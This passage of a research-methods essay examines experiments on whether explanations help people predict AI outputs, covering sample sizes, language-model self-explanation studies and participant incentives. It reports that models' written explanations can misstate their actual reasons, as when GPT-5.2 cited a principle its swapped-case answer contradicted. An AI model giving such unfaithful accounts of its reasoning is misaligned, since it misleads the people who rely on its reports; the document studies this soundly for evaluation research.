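or about 10 points. For 55% against 70%, it was about 6. If the true loss from 100% to 85% is the observed 6.6 points, the study had slightly less than an even chance of detecting it. Using the same formula as for the loan experiment, but with a one-tailed test and these standard deviations, an 80% chance would require

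2.485² × (0.237² + 0.179²) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 125

people per group, or about 160 with a two-sided test. Even then, the researchers would probably know only that slightly misplaced heatmaps do some harm. Showing that a true loss of 6.6 points is smaller than ten would take about 470 people per group, because the estimate would have to be precise enough to separate two numbers only 3.4 points apart.

Researchers in medicine also misjudge how much results will vary. In *Underpowering in randomized trials reporting a sample size calculation*, Vickers compared the assumed and observed standard deviations in trials from four major journals. The observed value was higher for 80% of outcomes, and about a quarter of the trials needed five times as many patients as planned. In a diet trial described in *Sample Size Calculation*, the standard deviation was 0.78 instead of the assumed 0.52. With the planned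 60 patients per group, this reduced the chance of detecting the expected effect from 80% to 45%.

Such mistakes can go in either direction. *Assessing variability and uncertainty in orthopedic randomized controlled trials* found that the median ratio of observed to assumed standard deviation in 62 studies was 1.0, with the middle half of the ratios between 0.76 and 1.32. Baer and colleagues' experiment had fairly large errors in both directions, with a ratio of 1.37 for fully correct heatmaps and 0.72 for the 55% ones.

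A pilot study might have revealed the problem, but a small pilot probably wouldn't have. *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* warns that small pilots give imprecise estimates of variation. If 15 people have a standard deviation of 17.3 points, the true value could easily be from 13 to 27 points, even if the scores follow a bell curve. It is safer to plan for a bad case, such as half of each group learning the rule perfectly and the other half guessing. The standard deviation on a 20-item test would then be about 26 points, and detecting a loss of 8.6 points would take about 115 people per group.

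### Learners and guessers

The 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps averaged 69% on the 20 test trials, but few of them scored close to that average. Twenty-three got at least 16 trials right, which someone guessing would do only 0.6% of the time, and most of the other 28 scored near 50%. If those 28 averaged exactly 50%, the 23 successful ones must have averaged about 92%. A mixture of two such groups would have a standard deviation of about 23 points, almost the same as the observed 23.7.

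In the groups whose heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Less accurate heatmaps apparently reduced the number of people who learned the rule, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate. The evidence from the 85% group was less clear, because its scores were widely spread but did not form two clusters.

A longer test would have made the experiment only slightly more sensitive. Even with an unlimited number of curves per person, the smallest detectable loss between 85% and 100% would have fallen only from about 10 points to 9, because most of the variation came from real differences between people. Counting learners instead of averaging scores would describe the result better, but it wouldn't add much sensitivity either. Detecting a fall in the share of learners from 45% to 30% would still require about 125 people per group.

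It is unclear why so many people failed to learn the rule from correct heatmaps. Some may not have tried, since the study was online and the researchers could not verify their effort. Participants were assigned at random, so careless people probably didn't cause the differences between groups, but they would have made those differences smaller. That makes a loss harder to detect and a large loss easier to rule out.

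People who learned the rule did so early. With fully correct heatmaps, average accuracy during training rose mostly over the first five trials and was clearly above chance by the seventh. In the other three groups, it was never clearly above chance during training, although the 85% group scored 62.5% in the test, about five standard errors above 50%. The training curves show average accuracy over all trials so far, so early guesses continue to pull them down. They also average over people, so a gradual rise could mean that everyone improved slowly or that some people suddenly understood the rule at different times.

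### Predicting well and describing the wrong rule

After the test, participants described in their own words what the AI used to tell the classes apart. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it mentioned local peaks or valleys.

| Heatmap correctness | Correct rule | Wrong rule | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

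Of the 23 people who saw fully correct heatmaps and predicted well, 12 described the right rule, 9 described a wrong one and 2 described none. In the same heatmap group, 12 of the 14 people who described the right rule predicted well. Among people who saw heatmaps that were 85% correct, only 8 of the 17 who described the right rule did. Knowing the rule may have been less useful when the heatmap didn't show the whole feature, though a brief mention of "peaks" could also count as a correct description without showing much understanding.

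Wrong answers included the overall trend of the curve and how much it varied. Participants who said the AI looked for a rising trend may have noticed the rising side of a peak and described it badly. Others may have learned to recognize the highlighted shapes without being able to put the difference into words. Nearly half of the people who could predict the AI couldn't say what it was doing, and researchers would have missed this if they had used only the predictions or only the written answers.

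People's opinions of their own understanding were a poor indicator of their scores. Among those shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of those whose heatmaps were 70% correct and 37% of those whose heatmaps were 55% correct, although nobody in these two groups predicted well. Baer and colleagues report that ratings of the explanations correlated with people's accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but mostly did not otherwise.

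The scores themselves partly explain this difference. In the 70% and 55% groups, roughly three-quarters of the variation between people's scores is luck, which no rating can track. The 85% group is a fairer test because its scores reflected real differences, and most of its correlations were also close to zero. But a correlation based on 51 people has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 in either direction, so the study can't show precisely when ratings become uninformative.

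### No real model and no group without heatmaps

The "AI" in the experiment was the rule that the researchers had used to generate the curves, not a trained network, so it was always right. A correct heatmap therefore highlighted both what the AI used and what determined the true answer. A real model can use features that don't determine the true answer, for example when a network identifies a wolf by the snow behind it. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the accuracy of the AI and of the heatmaps separately, which would show whether people notice when a correct heatmap reveals bad reasoning.

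The researchers moved a single region to one side, but real heatmaps may also highlight several unrelated places or consistently miss one kind of feature. The researchers defined correctness as overlap with the true feature because they could control it exactly. People who test explanations of real models more often change parts of the input and measure how the output responds. Nobody knows whether a heatmap with 85% overlap would score highly on such a test, so the percentages can't serve as a standard for existing methods.

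Because every group saw heatmaps, the study also can't show how much heatmaps help compared with feedback alone. If people given only feedback would have scored 50%, fully correct heatmaps added 19 points, and those that were 55% correct did almost nothing. If they would have scored 58%, fully correct heatmaps added only 11 points, and those that were 55% correct lowered scores by drawing people's attention to the wrong place. The results fit both possibilities. Adding a fifth group of 50 people without heatmaps would have given the study a better than 80% chance of detecting even the 11-point benefit in a two-sided test, if their scores varied about as much as those of the 55% group.

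## Language models' explanations of their own answers

Baer and colleagues could set the accuracy of their heatmaps, but nobody knows whether a language model's written explanation of its own answer is accurate. The explanation is more text from the same model, and it may give a reason that had little to do with the answer. Researchers can still test whether explanations help people predict what the model will answer next. In Hong and Roth's test with 28 volunteers, explanations raised prediction accuracy by two percentage points, which is small enough to be chance, while the volunteers became much more confident. Studies in which other language models made the predictions report larger gains, but these studies are poor evidence about people.

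### Predicting the answer to a follow-up question

Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with a language model. Dana reads that the model rejected Ben because his "existing debt is too high for this income", then predicts its answer for a borrower with the same income and half the debt. This is counterfactual simulation, but the explanation is a sentence instead of a weighted list. Researchers usually test two kinds of explanation: chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasons step by step before it answers, and after-the-fact explanations, where it justifies an answer it has already given.

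Most of these experiments use general-knowledge questions. Each explanation concerns a different question, so participants learn little about the model from earlier ones, and they usually get no feedback. But their existing knowledge of the subject can distort the result, because if the model is usually correct, they can often predict its answer by giving the true one.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such explanations, points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question more than once. Even someone who understood the model perfectly would then make some wrong predictions.

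### High scores without a comparison group

This line of research began with *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, in which Chen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to predict the yes-or-no answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers described the model as a robot and told the crowdworkers to mark its explanation "Not Helpful" if it didn't directly help with the follow-up question. Otherwise the crowdworkers had to predict "yes" or "no" based on the robot's claims, even when these were wrong. If the explanation left out a fact, they were to assume that the robot knew the correct one, and they could look it up.

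For example, the robot explains that Olympus Mons, a volcano on Mars, would stick out of the Mariana Trench because the volcano is about 22 kilometers tall and the trench is 11 kilometers deep. The follow-up question is whether the volcano would stick out of the Japan Trench. Annotators could look up that trench's depth, about 8 kilometers, and predict that the robot would answer "yes".

Annotators' predictions matched GPT-3.5's answers about 77% of the time and GPT-4's 81% to 84% of the time, depending on the kind of explanation. These percentages exclude the "Not Helpful" cases, about two-fifths of the total. There was no control condition without explanations, so the explanations' contribution to these scores is unknown. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If they did as well on the follow-ups, someone who ignored the explanations and looked up every answer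 would also have scored about 76%.

When Chen and colleagues made the model justify the answer it had rejected, the share of correct predictions fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The predictions therefore depended on the content of the explanation. But 38.2% is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the 45-point difference includes the harm done by a false explanation as well as any benefit from a normal one.

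Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the method to longer outputs. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a news summary, so they broke each explanation into separate claims, such as "the summary should include the key event". Human annotators then checked whether GPT-4 Turbo's summary of another article contained the element described in each claim. On average, 81% to 89% of the described elements appeared in news summaries, but only 51% to 59% appeared in replies to medical questions.

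The annotators could see the output they were judging, so their judgments measured whether the model did what it had described, not whether people could predict it. GPT-4 Turbo replaced the annotators in a larger evaluation of three models. Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that explanations help users "better predict" summaries, but they report no condition without explanations, and most readers would expect a news summary to include the key event anyway.

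### Twenty-eight volunteers and seven kinds of question

Hong and Roth added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. Their 28 unpaid volunteers were students who could read English well, and most used language models frequently. In the first round, they saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Each time, they had to predict whether GPT-4 would answer the follow-up question "yes" or "no", rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and give a reason.

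The researchers took 50 original questions and wrote or generated seven follow-ups to each. One original question was whether a bowling alley could use Dustin Hoffman's Oscars as pins, and GPT-4 answered "no". One follow-up was whether the alley could use them if they had the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

| How the follow-up question was made | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations | Change in points |
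|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a related question | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| GPT-4 wrote a related question | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a related question | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| New premise, as with the Oscars | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Relevant facts added | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Key term replaced by a synonym or broader term | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Quantity changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% | +2 |
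| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

People did best on the kinds of question where the model most often repeated its original answer. On questions with new premises, they scored worse than a coin toss in both rounds. An explanation may not help with these questions, as the Oscars example shows. GPT-4's explanation was that Oscars have a different shape from pins and that the game would damage them. The new premise removes the problem of shape but not the problem of damage, so a reader still has to guess which one affects the model's answer more.

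Hong and Roth write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for model judges. The human results don't support this. The paper gives 100 questions for each kind, which makes 700 answers per round if each question was answered once in each. Treating these answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.614 × 0.386 ÷ 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 ÷ 700) = 0.026

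or 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. If the 100 questions cover both rounds together, the standard error is 3.7 points. The six-point gain for added facts, the largest in the table, has a standard error of almost 6 points.

Hong and Roth acknowledge in their limitations section that the small sample reduces their power to detect small effects and that the results may not apply to other groups of people. They also describe the human gains as modest and uneven, which fits the data much better than the abstract does.

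### How a paired analysis would help

The same people probably answered the same questions in both rounds, although the calculation above assumes that different people answered different questions. The paper doesn't say so outright, but the second-round instructions include thanks for "continuing" and say the question will be "the same", and the published screenshots show the same item in both rounds.

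If each answer can be paired with another from the same person, a paired analysis is better. The simplest is McNemar's test, which counts only the answers that changed and compares how many went from wrong to right with how many went from right to wrong. A two-percentage-point gain in 700 answers means that 14 more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but whether that difference is significant depends on how many answers changed in total.

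| Answers that changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (5%) | 25 | 11 | 0.02 |
| 70 (10%) | 42 | 28 | 0.09 |
| 140 (20%) | 77 | 63 | 0.24 |
| 210 (30%) | 112 | 98 | 0.33 |

The gain would be significant only if about 50 answers or fewer had changed, and the paper doesn't report how many did. Running the test requires knowing whether each answer was right, who gave it, and which question and round it came from.

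A mixed-effects model of the same data could account for clustering by volunteer and by original question, which McNemar's test does not. Each volunteer gave about 25 answers per round, and each original question had seven follow-ups. However, no analysis could separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice, because everyone did the round without explanations first.

### More confident but hardly more accurate

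With explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, on a scale where 3 meant "moderately confident", 4 "confident" and 5 "very confident". Yet they got more than a third of these predictions wrong.

This increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how much the increase varied between people, but even if individual changes had a standard deviation of a full point, the average would be about six standard errors above zero. The explanations may not have caused all of the increase, since people may also feel surer the second time they see a question.

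The guidelines may have contributed too. They described the explanation as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", although it was about the original one. The explanation of the Oscars answer ended by repeating "no", so participants who took the guidelines literally had good reason to copy that answer and feel sure of it. The paper doesn't show how many participants read them that way.

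Participants' written reasons suggest how explanations can mislead. After GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that it would also call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Explanations worked better when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. Hong and Roth chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common either pattern was.

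Explanations that people find convincing may not help them predict a model's answers. Chen and colleagues had people rate how well explanations justified an answer, and found almost no correlation (about 0.01 to 0.02) between these ratings and the share of correct predictions. They argue that noisy annotations can't account for this, because different people's ratings correlated at about 0.38. But they wrote only ten follow-up questions for each explanation, and annotators could use only about six. If the true share of correct predictions is 80%, a score based on six questions varies by about 16 percentage points by chance. This would hide a modest correlation, though probably not a strong one.

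### Why model judges gained more

Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gained 30 to 32 points on average from explanations, and the stronger one, GPT-4.1, gained 15 to 16. These gains are not directly comparable to the two points that people gained, because the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to choose.

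The next table shows what happened when the judges read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. It averages the published results over all seven kinds of question.

| | Weaker judge, without → with | Stronger judge, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 52% → 85% | 64% → 81% |
| Right when answered | 84% → 87% | 84% → 86% |
| Right out of all questions | 44% → 74% | 54% → 70% |
| Right with coin tosses for skipped questions | 68% → 81% | 72% → 79% |

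Over 90% of each judge's gain came from answering more questions, since its accuracy on the questions it answered barely changed. The explanations may have made more questions answerable, or they may just have made the judges more willing to guess. Requiring the judges to answer every question in both rounds could have shown which. If the skipped questions are scored as coin tosses, the gains shrink to about 13 and 7 points. They would shrink further if the judges could do better than a coin toss on those questions.

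The table leaves out after-the-fact explanations because some of the published figures for them can't be right. For one kind of question, the weaker judge reportedly answered 33.2% of the questions but got 35.8% of all questions right.

Even without these problems, the judges would be poor substitutes for the volunteers. On the questions that people answered, a judge agreed with them 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. These figures match the weaker judge's results, and the stronger judge agreed with people only about 57% of the time. If a person were right on 63% of the questions and a judge on 81%, and their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.63 × 0.81 + 0.37 × 0.19, or 58%, of the questions. The observed agreement is hardly any higher. The weaker judge also gained about twice as much as the stronger one from the same explanations, so one judge's gain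 isn't even a good estimate of another's.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as much as they agreed with one another (0.49 versus 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But everyone in that experiment read the explanation and followed strict rules for interpreting it. A model can agree with people about what an explanation implies and still differ from them in what it could have predicted without one, and the gain from an explanation depends on both.

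### Explanations written by another model

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five language models made the predictions. They saw a model's answer about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and predicted that model's answer for another patient from the same dataset who differed in one or two attributes. They made each prediction both with and without the explanation, for 7,000 pairs of cases.

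Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The researchers also divided each gain by the largest gain possible, so a rise from 60% to 64% counts as 10% of the possible improvement, and a rise from 90% to 94% counts as 40%. The explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

Part of the shortfall arose because the models didn't always give the same answer. The researchers ran two of them repeatedly and calculated how well someone would do by always predicting the most likely answer. That person would have achieved 78% of the possible improvement for one model and 91% for the other. The actual explanations achieved about 35%, so most of the errors had another cause.

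Some explanations were badly misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Between 6% and 15% of each model's explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, across the ten models with this figure in the main results.

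The most useful comparison was with explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. If a model's own explanation reveals how it reached its answer, it should help more than the other model's explanation. The models' own explanations helped only slightly more. For the GPT-5 models, they achieved 35.9% of the possible improvement, compared with 31.7% for explanations from other models. Across five families of models, other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of a model's own, so most of the improvement came from information that another model could supply. Mayne and colleagues reasonably take the remainder as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves.

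Hong and Roth found something similar in their later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three small open models answered 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini had to predict each model's exact answer to the second question in each pair. The table shows the range of gains across the three models.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exact matches |
|---|---|
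| Step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 points |
| The most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed phrase | 10 to 17 points |
| After-the-fact explanation | 3 to 4 points |
| The most influential part of the passage, in a model's fluent rewording | about 2 points |
| The most influential word | −1 to 1 point |

Quoting a sentence from the passage helped the predictor far more than a fluent rewording did. Because the predictor was a model, this experiment can't show whether people would react the same way, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely a model's predictions resemble people's.

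Step-by-step reasoning helped the predictor partly because it described the passage. One passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. A model's reasoning included this detail, and the predictor then correctly expected the model not to give a founding date for the Eastern office. Any model that read the passage carefully could have provided the same hint. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points when the predictor anticipated Llama 3's behavior, and by 18 points on average for the other two models.

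The volunteers in the human experiment predicted the behavior of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Both of these studies of other models used language models as predictors. A new experiment could adapt the comparison from those studies for people. One group would read the model's own explanations, another would read a different model's explanations of the same answers, and a third would read none.

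Such an experiment could show whether explanations help people, but probably not whether a model's own explanations are better than an outsider's. Suppose people predict correctly 70% of the time without explanations and benefit from them as much as the predictors of the GPT-5 models did. They would score 80.8% with the model's own explanations and 79.5% with an outsider's. Detecting that difference would take about 16,000 independent answers per group.

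## Paying participants and screening their answers

A large sample doesn't help if participants click at random, or if they give the answer they believe is right instead of the one they expect from the model. Pay affects both problems. Participants who earn the same whatever they answer have little reason to study sixteen loan files closely, but if they can earn a bonus, they will try to work out which answers earn it.

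### Paying for the model's output

Suppose the bank adds a fourth borrower, David, who earns 40,000, owes 15,000 and later defaults. Subtracting twice his debt from his income leaves 10,000, so the model rejects him. Dana has worked out the model's rule and correctly predicts all four outputs. Eli, an experienced loan officer, ignores the model and correctly judges who will repay.

| | Dana's answer (matches the model) | Eli's answer (matches what happened) |
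|---|---|---|
| Ana | approve | approve |
| Ben | reject | approve |
| Carla | approve | reject |
| David | reject | reject |
| Earnings at $0.50 per correct prediction of the model | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Earnings at $0.50 per correct judgment of the borrower | $1.00 | $2.00 |

If the bank pays for correct judgments of the borrowers, Dana loses money by showing that she understands the model. If she notices this, she will stop predicting the model, and the bank may conclude that she learned nothing from its explanations.

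A bonus for matching the model's outputs adds little reward for understanding the model if it is nearly always correct. Suppose the bonus is $0.50 per match, and Eli gives the correct answer for each of 20 borrowers while Dana predicts every model output. If the model is right about 18 borrowers, Eli earns $9 and Dana earns $10. If it is right about 10, Eli earns $5 and Dana still earns $10. Balancing the items by model correctness, as Hase and Bansal did, would therefore also make a bonus more effective, although they didn't pay one.

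Researchers who copy a bonus from a neighboring field can easily reward the wrong behavior. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 papers on crowdworkers who make decisions with help from an AI in *Incentive-Tuning*. The studies that paid for performance most often measured it by accuracy. This makes sense when the goal is good decisions, but in a simulation experiment, paying for correct decisions would reward Eli. Kaur and colleagues also suggest rewarding people for being right when the AI is wrong, to discourage them from following it blindly. In a simulation experiment, an extra reward for predicting the model's mistakes would tempt participants to predict a mistake every time.

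The instructions, like the pay, have to make clear that participants' own preferences don't count. Zimmermann and colleagues did this without technical language by telling crowdworkers that a machine "favored" certain images and asking which of two it would favor more.

### What the studies paid

The next table compares the pay in five simulation experiments. The last column shows how much more a participant would have earned if their accuracy in predicting the model's outputs had been ten percentage points higher.

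| Study | Pay | Duration | Hourly pay | Value of ten more points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, failure prediction | $3 plus a bonus averaging $0.44 | 10.1 minutes (mean) | $20.42 | about 6 cents |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, exact answers | $3 plus a bonus averaging $0.44 | 24.5 minutes (mean) | $8.43 | about 9 cents |
| Hase and Bansal | $15 an hour | varied | $15 | nothing |
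| *Explain, Edit, and Understand* | $20, plus 10 cents per correct guess and 20 cents per flipped answer | 90 minutes | $13.33 before bonuses | 30 cents |
| Baer and colleagues | £3 | 12.3 minutes (median) | £14.63 | nothing |
| Hong and Roth | none (volunteers) | not applicable | none | nothing |

The 2018 question-answering paper gives only average payments, so the table assumes that they were the same for both tasks. It also assumes that the bonus, which was proportional to the score, started from zero, and that the typical worker scored as well as those who got feedback (76% in failure prediction and 51% for exact answers). On these assumptions, ten points were worth 0.44 × 10 ÷ 76, or about 6 cents, in failure prediction and 0.44 × 10 ÷ 51, or about 9 cents, for exact answers.

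Gaining ten points over the whole test earned a worker only 6 cents more in failure prediction and 9 cents more in exact-answer prediction. At the hourly rates in the table, workers earned those amounts in about 10 and 37 seconds respectively. Anyone who needed more extra time than that to gain ten points would have made more money by moving on to another job, so money was probably not what kept people trying. Only workers in the feedback condition saw a running score, which may have motivated them. Some of the benefit of feedback could therefore have come from extra effort.

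The review-editing study offered a more noticeable reward, up to $3 for guesses and $6 for flipped answers. A flip paid twice as much as a correct guess, so participants had a reason to save their effort for editing. The average results imply a total bonus of about $2.60 for people who saw no explanation of BERT and $3.90 for those who saw the highlights and cue words. Explanations that make a paid task easier also give people more reason to try, so they can raise scores partly through motivation. But a difference of $1.30 in a 90-minute session that already paid $20 is unlikely to explain why one group flipped more than twice as many answers in the test.

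The students on an hourly wage gained nothing by rushing, but people paid a flat fee per task earn more per hour if they finish sooner. Participants in the heatmap study received £3 for work that the researchers expected to take 20 minutes, or £9 an hour, but half of them finished in about 12 minutes or less. Someone who clicked through in six minutes would have earned £30 an hour. The flat fee may be one reason so many people failed to learn the rule from accurate heatmaps.

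Many researchers put little thought into pay. In the review by Kaur and colleagues, 52 of the 97 papers mentioned a bonus, but the researchers rarely explained how they chose the amount. Eight papers didn't mention pay at all, and only 12 discussed how it might have affected the results.

### Whether bonuses improve the answers

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues tested bonuses in randomized experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 1,000 workers earned $0.50 each for proofreading an article with 20 inserted spelling mistakes. Some were offered another $1 if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that others found, and they caught 1.3 more mistakes than workers without a bonus (p = 0.042). Workers promised the extra $1 unconditionally also caught 1.3 more, but cost $1.50 each instead of an average of $0.97.

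The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact target. Targets of 25% and 75% had similar effects, though only the effect of the 75% target was statistically significant. A target of 100% had no clear effect, perhaps because some workers gave up. A bonus of 5 cents made little or no difference. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which students answered fewer IQ questions correctly for a very small bonus than for none, possibly because the bonus weakened their wish to do well for its own sake. The 6 to 9 cents in the question-answering study may therefore have been too little to help.

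Bonuses also improved workers' ability to spot differences between pairs of images, but they had no significant effect on transcribing handwriting or speech. The researchers think bonuses work only when people can do better by trying harder. In the spelling and image tasks, workers who took longer did better, with each extra minute associated with 0.42 more spelling mistakes found or 0.17 more image pairs judged correctly. In the two transcription tasks, time and quality were not significantly related. Workers without a bonus already transcribed 95% of the handwriting correctly, so they had little room to improve. They transcribed only 75% of the speech correctly, but the speakers had strong accents, so listening harder may not have helped.

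Extra effort can improve predictions in some simulation experiments but not in others. Someone who has never seen the question-answering model's outputs can't guess its vocabulary by concentrating, whereas someone with feedback can study the examples more carefully. A bonus could therefore raise scores only among people who have something to learn from. If explanations take effort to read, they might appear useful only when participants can earn a bonus. Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot at fixed pay to check whether people who spend longer do better. In a simulation experiment, it would make sense to check this separately with and without explanations.

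This also counts against bonuses that depend on reaching a threshold, such as the $5 that one study in the 2026 review paid for accuracy above 65%. If people with explanations could reach 65% and people without them could not, only the first group would have a reason to try. Paying a fixed amount for each correct prediction gives everyone some reason to try. Another option from the review is to pick one answer at random and pay $1 if it is correct. On a 20-item test, this has the same expected value as paying 5 cents for each correct answer, but participants may care more about a dollar.

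On Mechanical Turk, even a flat fee can feel like payment for performance, because whoever posts a job can reject the work and withhold the fee. Ho and colleagues guaranteed payment to some workers if they found at least one spelling mistake. Among workers offered no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. In a simulation experiment, the fear of rejection could backfire, because a worker who expects the researchers to reject "wrong" answers may give the true answer instead of the model's.

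Studies of people using AI systems provide mixed evidence on the effect of incentives. Kaur and colleagues describe one study in which rewards affected how much people over-relied on the AI, and another in which the amount at stake had no effect on their trust in a model. The studies used different tasks and measured different things. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people predicting a model's behavior to a flat fee or a bonus and tested whether this changed how much explanations helped them.

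### Paying for honest confidence reports

The volunteers who rated their confidence for Hong and Roth faced no penalty for exaggerating it. A scoring rule is a formula that sets a person's pay based on the probability they report and the actual outcome. With a suitable rule, people earn the most on average by reporting what they believe.

The best-known example is the Brier score. Suppose Dana reports a probability p that the model will approve a borrower. The bank pays her 1 − (1 − p)² dollars if the model approves and 1 − p² dollars if it rejects. If she really believes that the chance of approval is 70%, her expected pay is

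0.7 × [1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.3 × [1 − p²] = 0.79 − (p − 0.7)²

The squared term penalizes any difference between her report and her belief, so her best choice is to report 70%. A simpler rule, which pays her the probability she gave to whatever the model did, doesn't make reporting her belief the best choice.

| Dana reports | Expected pay, Brier rule | Expected pay, simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
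| 60% | $0.78 | $0.54 |
| 70% (her real belief) | $0.79 | $0.58 |
| 90% | $0.75 | $0.66 |
| 100% | $0.70 | $0.70 |

Under the simpler rule, Dana should claim to be certain even though she isn't, but doing so under the Brier rule would cost her 9 cents per borrower on average.

The rule also pays participants less if they are overconfident. A participant who predicts 63% of a model's answers correctly, about as many as the volunteers did with explanations, but always claims to be 90% sure would earn about 70 cents per answer. If she reported 63%, she would earn 77 cents. Even if she reported 50% every time, as if she were guessing, she would earn 75 cents.

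Small exaggerations cost little, however. Dana loses only a cent by reporting 80% instead of 70%, and she may not notice. People who dislike risk also have a reason to report something closer to 50%, because that makes their pay more predictable. And few people will work out the best strategy from the formula. One study that Kaur and colleagues reviewed paid bonuses based on the Brier score, explained in a tutorial that honest estimates paid best, and then tested whether participants had understood.

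### Random answers and attempts to catch them

Suppose 20% of participants in each group choose "approve" or "reject" at random. The others would score 60% without explanations and 70% with them. The observed averages are then

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58% and 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

so a gain of ten points becomes eight. The bank would then need about 56% more people to detect it. If long explanations bored people and 30% of that group guessed, compared with 10% of the control group, the gain would shrink to five points (64% against 59%).

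In the loan experiment, a good comprehension question asks which answer would earn the bonus when the model rejects a borrower who will clearly repay. An attention check catches people who aren't reading. Wu and colleagues included one trial in which the AI told participants to select a particular answer. They had warned participants about such trials, and six of 320 failed the check.

Researchers also check for people who answer implausibly fast. In a recruitment test with two reviews, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* dropped workers who guessed the model's answer within five seconds or skipped the editing. It also required workers to have completed more than 500 earlier jobs with an approval rate of at least 99%. This screening happened before the main study, so it could not make the groups differ. But it may have made the participants more diligent than most people, so the results may not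 apply to someone who skims an explanation at work.

Low accuracy doesn't reliably show that a participant was careless. Wu and colleagues excluded ten more people who got less than half of the 12 fact-checking questions right. Someone guessing at random on 12 true-or-false questions falls below 50% only 39% of the time, so the rule misses most guessers. It did little harm in that experiment because everyone saw all the conditions. In an experiment with separate groups, if the explanations helped, more people would fall below 50% in the control group than in the group that saw explanations. Removing them would raise the control group's average and hide part of the benefit.

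### Exclusions after assignment

Exclusions can also create the appearance of a benefit, as in the example of the rejected hotel-review edits. This can also happen when only one group has to pass a test. Suppose the bank's explanations are useless, and each group contains 60 careful people who score 80% and 40 careless ones who score 50%. Both groups average 68%. The bank then gives the group with explanations a quiz on how to read the weighted lists and removes the 25 careless people who fail. The remaining 75 people average 74%. The control group saw no lists, so it takes no quiz and keeps all its careless members. Its average stays at 68%, and the explanations appear to add six points.

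Hase and Bansal used a screening test of this kind to check whether students understood the test procedure and their assigned explanation method. Two students failed. The researchers compared each student's scores before and after the explanations, so differences in general ability matter less here than in the bank's example. But a student who can't follow an explanation is unlikely to gain from it, and with about three people per condition, losing one could change the result.

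Baer and colleagues avoided the problem because they screened people before assigning them, and nobody met their preregistered exclusion rules. Two people in the group with the least accurate heatmaps withdrew after assignment, and the researchers replaced them. Losing two out of about 50 people could hardly change the conclusions, but in a longer experiment, frustrated participants might leave one group much more often than another.

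When a check has to come after assignment, both groups should take the same one. Researchers can also analyze everyone they assigned, including people who failed. This usually gives a smaller gain because careless people remain in the data, but it keeps the groups comparable. Reporting both analyses, with the number of exclusions in each group, lets readers judge how much the result depends on the exclusions. Wu and colleagues paid every participant, whether or not they kept that person's data.

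### Answers from language models

A participant who lets a chatbot answer may pass all these checks, because they assume that a careless participant answers badly. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize research abstracts and estimated from their keystrokes and writing style that 33% to 46% had used a language model. The sample was small, and chatbots save more time on a summary than on a choice between two buttons. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), a larger team that included the same researchers estimated the rate at about 30% for a similar task. Asking workers not to use language models and making them harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

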